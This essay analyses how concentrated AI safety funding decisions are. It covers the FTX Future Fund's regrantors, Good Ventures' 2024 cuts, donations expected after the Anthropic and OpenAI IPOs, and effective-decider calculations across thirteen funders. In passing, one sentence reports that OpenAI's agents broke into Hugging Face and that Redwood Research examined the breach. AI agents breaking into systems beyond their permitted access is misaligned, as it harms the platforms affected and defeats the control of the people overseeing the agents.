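Regrantors directed less than a quarter of the fund's money but about half of what it spent on AI. Some of this could be due to the biggest regrant, $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. Without that grant, AI's share of the regrantors' money falls to about 23%, which is still three times its share of the money for projects found by staff.

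The regrantors also made nearly all the small grants. For instance, they gave Thomas Kwa $37,500 for AI safety research and made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research, mostly in AI safety. A staff of about five with a billion dollars to spend would have had little time for grants this small.

Measured by money, the fund's decisions were still quite concentrated. Staff chose the open-call grants and the grants they had found themselves, which together made up 76% of the money granted. The effective number of deciders was therefore at most 1 / 0.76², or about 1.7. For AI alone, the staff's share was about 48%, so the number could have been as high as 4.4. If the regrantors had spent the whole $100 million, both upper limits would probably have been higher.

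The regrantors broadened what got funded, mostly by finding projects through people the staff didn't know. Beckstead and colleagues thought that they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the opportunities the regrantors funded. But they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor, so deference probably mattered for only about $6 million. The fund had expected that other funders would have paid for most of the best grants its staff found themselves, and its experience confirmed this.

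### The collapse of FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw money that it didn't have. The Future Fund shut down the same month, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The regrantors lost their budgets along with the staff, so they could no longer fund the promising students and researchers they knew.

The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, which draws on Reuters reporting, describes some grantees who had no funding. Others had received money but feared they would have to pay it back, or faced an ethical dilemma because the money might have belonged to FTX's customers.

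Their fear was reasonable. After a bankruptcy, the people in charge of the company's remaining assets can ask a court to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, so that they can repay its creditors. Donations are particularly exposed to these "clawbacks" because the company received nothing of similar value in return. A research group with $200,000 of FTX money in the bank couldn't safely hire anyone with it until it knew whether it could keep the money.

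When the main donor stopped, a grantee that had won over several regrantors was no safer than one that had won over a single member of staff. Suppose a group gets its budget from three regrantors, and each has a 10% chance of losing interest next year. If they decide independently, the chance that the group loses all three is 0.1%. But if they share a donor with a 5% chance of failing, the group's chance of losing everything is at least 5%, fifty times as high. Adding a fourth regrantor funded by the same donor would hardly reduce that risk.

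Individuals who had lost small grants could turn to the Long-Term Future Fund, but the collapse had left it short of money too.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not take on new causes in the near term. It said the cuts were less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it expected to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. It also acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

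According to the announcement, Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. Alexander Berger gave an example of where they differed: his staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Outsiders seldom see such disagreements when a funder approves nearly everything its staff propose.

Berger's figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Good Ventures gave roughly $550 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2024. Five percent of that is about $27 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2024 round of about $19 million. The cuts covered animal welfare as well as AI, so AI safety lost only part of the $27 million.

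Neither organisation published a list of the areas or groups that Good Ventures had dropped, as *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* points out. The fullest account for AI safety comes from Benjamin Todd, who had just been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed four kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

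- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions that would remain even if developers solved alignment, such as whether AI systems are sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, a movement devoted to clearer thinking with a long-standing interest in AI risk, including LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI
- outreach to high-school students, by groups such as Non-trivial

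Todd also listed work that Good Ventures wasn't funding, or was only partly funding, for other reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. The law prevents foundations from giving to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess technical safety groups, and its staff had judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, to be below their bar for funding. The last two gaps came from the decider, so a second donor who relied on the same staff would probably not have filled them.

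The limits on funding conservative groups were unclear even to the staff. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy" and rejected the claim that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of centre. A fuzzy boundary may put off more groups than a clear one, because a grant the donor might refuse takes as long to investigate as one the donor will accept.

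### Why Good Ventures withdrew

Good Ventures said its reason was a shortage of time and energy. It had added many new areas in a couple of years, and its leaders had underestimated how much attention each would need. They wanted to focus on fewer strategies, ones they believed in more strongly.

This didn't satisfy everyone. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why research on digital minds should take more of the leaders' attention than technical AI safety. Oliver Habryka suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna were worried about their reputation. Moskovitz answered many of the comments himself. He said he thought the areas were all valuable in expectation, but had downsides for the effective altruism movement as well as for him and Tuna. For example, he thought work on digital minds encouraged people to believe that concern about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious.

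He objected when people reduced this to public relations. Defending a grant also took attention and political influence and caused stress, and he considered his capacity for these more limited than his money. Good Ventures had made its cuts where it had little conviction and expected the most pain. These explanations are reasonably consistent, since a controversial grant takes more of a donor's time, and a donor who isn't convinced by the grant will resent that more.

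Moskovitz also felt responsible for the effects of his grants. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote, and he did not want to find out again that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He was unwilling to defer to the rationality community by default because he had disagreed with the results of too many grants. He added that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either.

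In Aghion and Tirole's model, a donor who trusts her agent less has more reason to study the projects herself. Moskovitz and Tuna had no time to study more projects, so they funded fewer areas instead. A donor can enforce this kind of limit with little effort, because a grant's topic is easy to check.

A commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent regrantor and then say it didn't control the choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive. In 2019, Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz said that many people in the city still disliked Good Ventures for backing Boudin, even though he hadn't voted for Boudin himself. If the public holds a donor responsible for grants made several steps away, the donor can still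 get the blame when a regrantor chooses the grants.

The FTX collapse had made this harder for Moskovitz to bear. He recalled that he had never thought two big funders were enough, but had seen FTX's arrival as "momentum" towards having many. After FTX failed, Good Ventures was again by far the largest donor and attracted most of the complaints. He said he had long put up with funding areas he doubted, until it became too much. FTX's collapse may therefore have contributed to Good Ventures' withdrawal from those areas, though his own lack of conviction about them was probably the bigger cause.

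### The argument over other donors

Habryka, whose organisation was among those affected, objected most strongly. He argued that the cuts fell on the community behind most of the movement's achievements. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building alternatives. He said its staff had declined to fund Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to let other donors support the same causes, and that he had largely stopped working on it as a result. This second complaint is about the deciders rather than the donor, and concerns decisions made before the withdrawal.

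Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about what attracts new donors. Habryka credited the unusual work with bringing in Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and predicted that less of it would mean less money for AI safety. Moskovitz thought the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders, partly because of the controversies. They may both be right, since a donor who enjoys strange ideas will have different reasons to give from one who wants to avoid bad press. A field with only one main donor can't easily suit both kinds of donor.

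Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, and he called this a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a matter of judgement. He apologised to the grantees for the surprise and described the field's dependence on one funder as a structural risk.

### Where the dropped groups found money

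Todd guessed that many groups in the areas he listed could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. He also estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than Good Ventures' in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. A project that did twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures required might therefore still get no funding.

These are one evaluator's rough estimates, and they cover groups with other obstacles as well as those that Good Ventures had dropped. But the size of the 2024 round supports the general picture. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to distribute $5 million to $15 million but allocated over $19 million. Todd attributes this to the good opportunities, and he thought many gaps still remained. Smaller donors reacted too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented that the article had persuaded him to sell $200,000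 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, to donate the money quickly.

Some groups replaced at least part of the funding they had lost. Lightcone faced a major shortfall at the end of 2024 but raised more than $1.1 million in a month. Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation also did well in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Open Philanthropy's staff reported directing tens of millions of dollars from other donors toward work on global catastrophic risks within about a year, including some to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

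Others had a harder time. Non-trivial had received $1 million through the Future Fund's open call in 2022, so it lost a donor in both exits, and by Todd's count it was $1 million short at the end of 2024. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, which McCaleb founded, promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but the other projects had no secure funding. A contributor answering *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* guessed that Rethink Priorities had also lost significant money for research on digital sentience. It had raised some replacement funding, but without long-term commitments. Digital sentience research was a new field with few other funders, so losing one donor mattered more than it would have in an established field.

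Good Ventures has since relaxed its limits. On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that it would again consider funding work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-run future. He didn't consider this a huge change, because his staff could already send many such projects to other donors. But sixteen months is a long time for a group that lost its funding in 2024 to keep its researchers together.

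### How much the deciders could protect

Open Philanthropy's staff kept their jobs in 2024, and many still believed in the groups Good Ventures had dropped, but they could help those groups only by finding other donors. The Future Fund's regrantors were in the same position after FTX collapsed, except that they had no organisation behind them and few other donors to call.

FTX's collapse cut off funding for every AI safety topic at once. It probably did the most harm to people whom only a regrantor had noticed, since other funders would have known about the larger groups. Good Ventures withdrew much less money, but because it chose what to drop, it narrowed the field by topic and political outlook. Grantees could lose their funding even if their work was excellent.

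Having more deciders would not have saved a grant in either case, but it did affect what was funded while the money lasted. The Future Fund's regrantors put a much larger share of their money into AI than its staff did when funding projects they had found themselves. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators made their own judgements about the groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. This mattered because Tallinn's money would have been less useful to those groups if he had given it through a staff that had already turned them down.

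Through Lightcone Commons, Moskovitz can now draw on evaluators chosen by Habryka, his most persistent critic in 2024, and still decline to fund anything he would hate to be responsible for.

### Regrantors with several donors

Manifund also uses regrantors, but more than one donor funds them. Austin Chen founded it in 2023 after working on Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million through a regrantor. Manifund's thirteen regrantors gave away an average of about $154,000 each in 2025, close to the bottom of the Future Fund's range of budgets. Across all its programmes, Manifund moved about $6 million that year and expected to move about the same in 2026.

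In a comment on Todd's article, Chen offered to work with anyone who gives more than $50,000 a year, either to sponsor new regrantors or to find existing ones who share the donor's values.

Grantees face different risks depending on whether donors sponsor particular regrantors or support the whole programme. Suppose four donors give equal amounts to support twelve regrantors. If they pool the money and one donor leaves, every regrantor loses a quarter of their budget. If each donor instead sponsors three regrantors, one donor's departure leaves those three with nothing and doesn't affect the other nine. Pooling is safer for a group that relies on a single regrantor. But a donor who, like Moskovitz, wants to stand behind every grant may give only if she can choose the regrantor.

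## New donors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the few advisers available to them

At the FTX Future Fund, more than a hundred people could direct one donor's money. By contrast, the AI companies may soon produce thousands of people able to give large sums, with only a few dozen people choosing AI safety grants for a living.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. An Associated Press article that KSL carried puts its value at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Many of its 5,300 employees have also become rich, but many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

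Forbes estimates that the co-founders hold roughly equal stakes, so each has promised about $16 billion. That is not far short of the $21 billion that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz hold personally and in Good Ventures. If even two or three co-founders chose to fund AI safety, Good Ventures would no longer dominate the supply of money.

### Pledges, gifts and grants

Most of the money in the headlines has not reached a charity yet.

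| Money | Amount | Stage in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-founders' pledges | About $112 billion at the offer price | Promised |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, about $80 billion | Under Anthropic's control |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | Perhaps $23 billion and $53 billion | Promised |
| Shares that staff donated in August, with the match | About $2.7–4 billion | In charitable hands |
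| Grants to AI safety from all of this | No public total | Paid to grantees |

The figures for the fund and the staff pledges come from UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic matches employees' share donations to charity three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for staff pledges made before 30 September. Employees might not fulfil all their pledges, and the co-founders' promises do not appear to be legally binding. Anthropic says these commitments together total roughly 20% of its shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

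The August donations are the clearest sign that money is moving. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match them and handed over about 28 million shares in October, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Staff had donated about 9 million shares if Anthropic matched every gift three to one, or 28 million if it matched every gift one to one. Their gifts were therefore worth between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, and the match brought the total to between $2.7 billion and $4 billion.

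Some of this money is probably in donor-advised funds, since Anthropic works with companies that provide them. It can stay there indefinitely, because American law sets no deadline for granting it to charities. Donor-advised funds in the United States held over $326 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than a third of the accounts make no grants in a given year.

AI safety will also have to compete with other causes. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that it will do well, but charities working on global health and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. At least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave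 is waiting on the AI IPOs*). One-twentieth of that would give AI safety $2 billion a year, compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026.

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, points out in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately. If the company's value collapsed, future gifts would shrink, but grantees would not have to fear clawbacks of money they had already received, as FTX's grantees did.

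### The number of grantmakers

In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. When he also counted programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring jobs, his estimate rose to 70 to 90. Hazell had just spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving and was about to join the Astralis Foundation.

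If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. At $3 billion, each would be responsible for $50 million to $100 million unless their number grew, and it has grown much more slowly than AI wealth. Hazell estimates that Coefficient's programme staff for global catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by another factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year.

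Luke Muehlhauser made a stronger claim in a May appeal for grantmakers. He said dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance grants and investments within several years, but that most of the money was waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers.

Both men had seen the problem themselves. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw promising proposals rejected or left in the queue because nobody had time to assess them. The growth of Coefficient's technical safety team also supports the argument. The team tripled in about a year, to only three grant investigators in November 2025, and its grants more than tripled. The team judged that each dollar still did about as much good as before. If the field had been short of good projects, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse.

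But both had reasons to stress the shortage. Muehlhauser was recruiting for his own team, and Hazell listed his next employer among the places where readers might apply. In the comments on Hazell's essay, Scott Alexander asked why the many bright young people who want such jobs couldn't fill them. Hazell answered that the scarcest people were fairly senior, with perhaps six years of experience, and could manage others and set strategy. Alexander later complained that organisations appeal for help and then turn away thousands of capable people who put effort into applying.

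Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell about seniority. He named four colleagues who had joined his team during or soon after their studies and had directed large sums within 18 months. Another commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, and that readers would want to know this before applying. Someone else argued that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and that Coefficient should publicly work out what had gone wrong before drawing in even more of the field's talent.

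The shortage seems real, in the sense that money and good proposals are both waiting, but employers cause some of it. Hazell himself thinks Coefficient has hired too slowly. He explains that a manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out, but a grantmaker's judgement is much harder to check quickly, so organisations hesitate to trust grantmakers with large budgets.

The effect of hiring on decision concentration depends on who hires. If Coefficient doubled its AI staff, applicants would wait less, but Coefficient would still be one decider.

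Some of the work doesn't need a grantmaker. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays $10,000 for a project proposal that it publishes and $1,000 for an idea it uses, even if the author doesn't want to run the project. It then helps find a leader and funders. Funders still have to approve the money, but outsiders can decide what to propose.

### Longview Philanthropy

For a new donor without staff, Longview Philanthropy is the main alternative to Coefficient. In 2025 it had six AI grantmakers and directed over $60 million, or about $10 million per grantmaker. According to Manifund's bulletin, it expects to give more than $160 million in 2026, which would be about $27 million per grantmaker if the team hadn't grown.

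The public knows little about its clients, except that its full service is for people who give more than $1 million a year.

Longview can recommend a wider range of projects privately than it can support through a fund with many donors. Its Emerging Challenges Fund looks for projects with a "legible" case that will appeal to many kinds of donors. Suppose a fund has 20 donors, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a politically contentious project. The chance that none of them objects is 12% (0.9²⁰), so a manager who wants to keep everyone happy will avoid such a project. But as a private adviser to the same 20 people, Longview could offer it to the 18 or so who wouldn't object.

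Private advice therefore makes good use of clients' different tastes and tolerance for controversy, but like Coefficient's advice, it does less for a group whose work the grantmakers underrate. Longview has six grantmakers covering all of AI safety, so it may also have nobody who knows that kind of work well.

### Why a busy donor follows an adviser

An Anthropic engineer with a full-time job might want to give away $5 million a year in ten grants. If it takes her 40 hours to investigate each grant, she needs 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An adviser who recommends the same ten grants to 20 clients also spends 400 hours, which is 20 hours per client. Each extra client lowers that figure, so donors have good reason to share advisers even if they would prefer to be independent.

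Established advisers also have better information. Muehlhauser points out that Coefficient has seen the results of hundreds of AI grants and has access to private information about grantees. A new adviser can read the same public research but can't easily find out why a previous project failed. Donors will therefore tend to choose advisers who already have many clients, which gives those advisers still more influence.

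Advisers also protect donors from people seeking their money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that anyone who could get a future billionaire's email address would be "knocking down their door". He had met a couple of Anthropic employees but thought his relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more. If other charities think the same way, they will take their best ideas to advisers first, and a donor without an adviser will see fewer of those ideas.

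Some of Anthropic's staff have an advantage over most rich people because they work on AI safety themselves. An interpretability researcher may be able to judge an interpretability proposal better than any adviser. She learns what the project is worth with very little effort, so she has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over that grant. She is more likely to follow an adviser on grants for AI policy or field-building.

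Donors from Anthropic could add many independent deciders for small technical grants. They could also share blind spots, because they work for the same company and many know the same people. They might all be reluctant to fund an idea that Anthropic tried and abandoned.

### What would make new donors bring new deciders

If new donors bring $1 billion a year to AI safety, and three advisers direct 50%, 30% and 20% of it, the effective number of deciders is 2.6, however many donors there are. Donors could change that number in several ways.

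| Change | Effective deciders |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone follows the three advisers | 2.6 |
| Donors spread their money equally among the three advisers | 3.0 |
| A hundred small donors, with 10% of the money between them, decide alone | 3.2 |
| One donor with a third of the money hires her own staff | 3.6 |
| Two donors with a quarter of the money each hire separate staffs | 4.5 |

In each of the last three cases, the other donors divide their money among the advisers in the original proportions. Measured by money, one very rich donor with her own staff adds more than a hundred small donors who choose for themselves do.

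The co-founders could easily afford staffs of their own. A co-founder who gave $16 billion to AI safety over 20 years would give $800 million a year. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to move $30 million to $100 million in the first year, and at that rate $800 million would take 8 to 27 grantmakers. Two or three foundations giving this much could need as many grantmakers as Hazell thinks exist.

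They would naturally start by recruiting people who have done the job before. Hazell moved from Coefficient to Astralis, and Lowe Lundin moved from Astralis to the new Transformative AI Fund. A new foundation may therefore have its own budget while its staff bring habits and contacts from an old one. That would make it more like the older foundations at first, but it would still count as a new decider, because its leaders could set different priorities and an applicant could get a second hearing.

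Donors who can't afford staff could ask two advisers for recommendations before either knows what the other has said. They could also sponsor a regrantor or use Lightcone Commons, where they can bring an evaluator from outside the usual circle. All of these options take more time than accepting one adviser's list. Berger has said there is a lot of room for other organisations and that he doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. But a donor who doesn't look for another adviser will quite likely end up with Coefficient or Longview.

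### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund

At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the company and can appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the stake at $130 billion, a figure from October 2025. At OpenAI's early 2026 valuation of about $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

One foundation owns all this wealth, and its own board and staff decide on the grants. It hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on life sciences. The work that matters most for AI safety is on "AI resilience", society's ability to withstand the risks of AI, and the team for this is very small. The foundation is a new large donor that doesn't need Coefficient's advice. It also adds at least one decider, but applicants whom its few AI grantmakers turn down have no other way to get its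 money.

The foundation may also give less to AI safety than its size suggests. It would have to sell a great many shares to turn its 26% stake into grants quickly, and some of what it spends will go to health and other causes. Its power over the board could affect AI safety more than its grants do.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than an independent charity. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported in October that the plan needed stockholders' approval and that Anthropic had not yet disclosed how it would govern the fund, who could receive money or when. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%. Later reports disagree on whether the fund has received its shares, but either way, Anthropic controls the wealth until the fund makes grants.

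The co-founders will probably be able to make the final decisions about the fund if they want to. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The fund's shares carry no vote. The seven people who have promised $112 billion of their own money therefore also control the company that owns the fund, and could shape the fund's giving as well as their own.

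The fund may not support AI safety. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research in-house and wants the fund to support other kinds of giving. Anthropic's main example is AI's effect on jobs, and it says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations. Until the fund makes a grant in AI safety, it is too early to count the $80 billion as money for the field.

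### When donors own shares in the companies that grantees scrutinise

Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of the policy, now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and used to approve Open Philanthropy's grants with Tuna. According to Transformer, he has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from its shareholders.

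Pledging shares to charity weakens a donor's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A co-founder who has $20 billion in shares and pledges 80% of them keeps $4 billion. If a critical report lowers the share price by 1% before she has sold or donated any, she loses $40 million and her pledge loses $160 million. Even if she cares nothing for her own wealth, she might regret the second loss, because that money could have paid for good work.

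Donors can influence nonprofits without pressuring them. A nonprofit may soften a report because it hopes for a grant next year, or choose a different subject from the start. Transformer expects little of the new money to go to MIRI or to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

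Her accusation is hard to test. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but Coefficient's staff may think that her strategy won't work. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This counters the charge of personal greed, but the nonprofit's stake is still worth more when Anthropic does well.

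There is some evidence that such donors will pay for embarrassing investigations. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, was one of the outside groups that examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so this is only weak evidence that people with Anthropic shares would fund an equally damaging investigation of Anthropic.

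If people from both companies become donors, each group may be happy to fund scrutiny of the other's company. But both groups would lose from policies that slowed the whole industry, such as a pause in development or very strict licensing. Organizations that advocate these policies have the most reason to look for donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere.

A related problem, according to Stan, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their market value. A serious accident could reduce share prices and therefore the budgets of the people who investigate it. Donors can limit this risk by selling shares early and paying for several years of work in advance, but some employees can't sell until spring.

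An adviser can pool several donors' money so that a grantee doesn't know whose shares paid for its work. But if most of the adviser's clients hold shares in Anthropic, the adviser has its own reason to avoid upsetting them. A donor who would gladly have funded a critic of the company may then never hear about that critic.

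## Counting donors and deciders across the whole field

Advisers rarely name their clients, so nobody can count the field's donors exactly. Deciders are easier to count, because most funders publish or at least hint at what they give. Manifund collects these figures in its bulletin, and the 1 November 2026 edition covers thirteen funders. One of them, the GTR AI Safety Fund, is new. The German investor Jan Beckers launched it in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years.

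The table gives Manifund's estimates in millions of dollars, with the people who pay, choose and can refuse.

| Funder | Donors | Deciders | Who else can block a grant | Overlap with other funders | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | One staff, with 43 people on AI teams | Good Ventures; advised donors, for their own money | Moskovitz also gives through two other funders | 409 | 1,000 |
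| OpenAI Foundation | Itself, from its OpenAI shares | A small AI resilience team | Its board | Hired the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Private clients | Ten people on its AI programme | Clients, for advised grants | Recommends some of the same groups as Coefficient | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Not public | Its own staff | Not public | None known | 30 | 100 |
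| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen, none dominant | Its own staff | Not public | None known | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn; in 2026 also Moskovitz | Twelve evaluators | The donors and the company that runs the fund | Mowshowitz also evaluates for Lightcone Commons | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Fifteen evaluators, and the donors themselves | Each donor, for their own money | Evaluators who work for three other funds | 0 | 45 |
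| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several, not public | JueYan Zhang | Not public | Zhang advises Schmidt Sciences and is a speculator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Its own staff | Not public | Zhang is on an advisory board | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | Its own staff | Not public | Coefficient is a major donor | About 0 | 11 |
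| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | A team of four | Not public | None known | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Many | Regrantors and individual donors | Manifund, on legal grounds and mission | Zhang's fund pays some grants through it | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | Many | Lowe Lundin | Centre for Effective Altruism | Lundin also evaluates for Lightcone Commons | 1.2 | 4 |

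### A second donor and more vetoes

Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. The fund recommended 115 grants worth $63.13 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The fund had planned $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track but recommended $31.22 million, well over twice the amount for the Main Track.

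The round also showed how many people can stop a grant. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the fund, acknowledged that it had not facilitated some applications its evaluators recommended. The company doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October, the fund withdrew its recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable.

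The company now consults a panel of nine outside organisations on disputed grants. The panel gave opinions on 30 to 35 proposals but has no veto. One of its four named members is the research organisation FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters, so at least one grantee also advises the fund on other people's grants.

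An effective number reflects none of this because it counts only money that was given out. If a company blocked a fifth of the funding its evaluators wanted to give, each evaluator's share of the remaining money could stay the same.

### The effective number of deciding organisations

Eight of the thirteen funders have a 2025 figure large enough to count. They gave about $566 million, and Coefficient directed 72% of it. Dividing the square of the total by the sum of the squared amounts gives the same effective number as calculating it from shares.

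2025: 566.2² / (409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) = 320,582 / 173,368 ≈ 1.8

Coefficient accounts for 96% of the denominator, so the effective number depends little on how the other seven are arranged. It would be 1.7 if they merged into one organisation and 1.9 if they split into hundreds of tiny ones.

The same calculation for 2026 uses all thirteen funders, which expect to give $1,852 million.

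2026: 1,852² / 1,130,922 ≈ 3.0

The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about half of this rise. Without its $250 million, the effective number would be 2.4. Manifund estimated that amount after the foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. If it gives only $130 million, the effective number will be 2.8.

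Most overlaps between funders barely change these results. Counting the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons as a single decider, which would greatly exaggerate their overlap, lowers the 2026 figure by only about 0.02. But if the grantmakers at Coefficient and Longview always agreed, the two would count as one decider, and the figure would fall from 3.0 to 2.2. Nobody outside the two organisations knows how often they disagree.

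Even a small overlap in reviewers can matter a great deal to small applicants. According to *Find funding fast*, the platform grantmaking.ai recruited three of Manifund's regrantors as its first reviewers. It received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects, an average of about $30,000 each. An applicant seeking a grant of that size who had already failed to convince those regrantors would have faced them again, though $1 million is too little to noticeably change a field-wide total.

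### How reliable the amounts are

Manifund bases Coefficient's 2025 figure on public grant lists, which are incomplete and keep changing. The 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund, one of the two lists Manifund uses, fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks to 1 October, apparently because Coefficient changed some grants' dates or categories. The 2026 lists are worse, since they show $287 million but leave out the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman, which total at least $240 million.

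Manifund's figures also depend on what it counts as AI safety. Its 2025 total for Coefficient includes the whole GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the total would be $324 million and the effective number would be 2.1. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for all catastrophic risks, although Coefficient expects to commit that much to AI alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million covers every cause it funds, not just AI.

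There is little data on some funders. JueYan Zhang's fund publishes no yearly accounts, so its $15 million figure for 2025 is a guess. In Trace, the database of AI safety grants that Manifund launched in August 2026, itemised grants account for only 9% of the money attributed to Zhang's fund. *Announcing Trace* argues that rough estimates are more helpful than nothing, which seems right as long as readers can tell which numbers are estimates. At least one estimate has already needed correcting, because the Long-Term Future Fund gave away $1.2 million in 2025, not $3 million.

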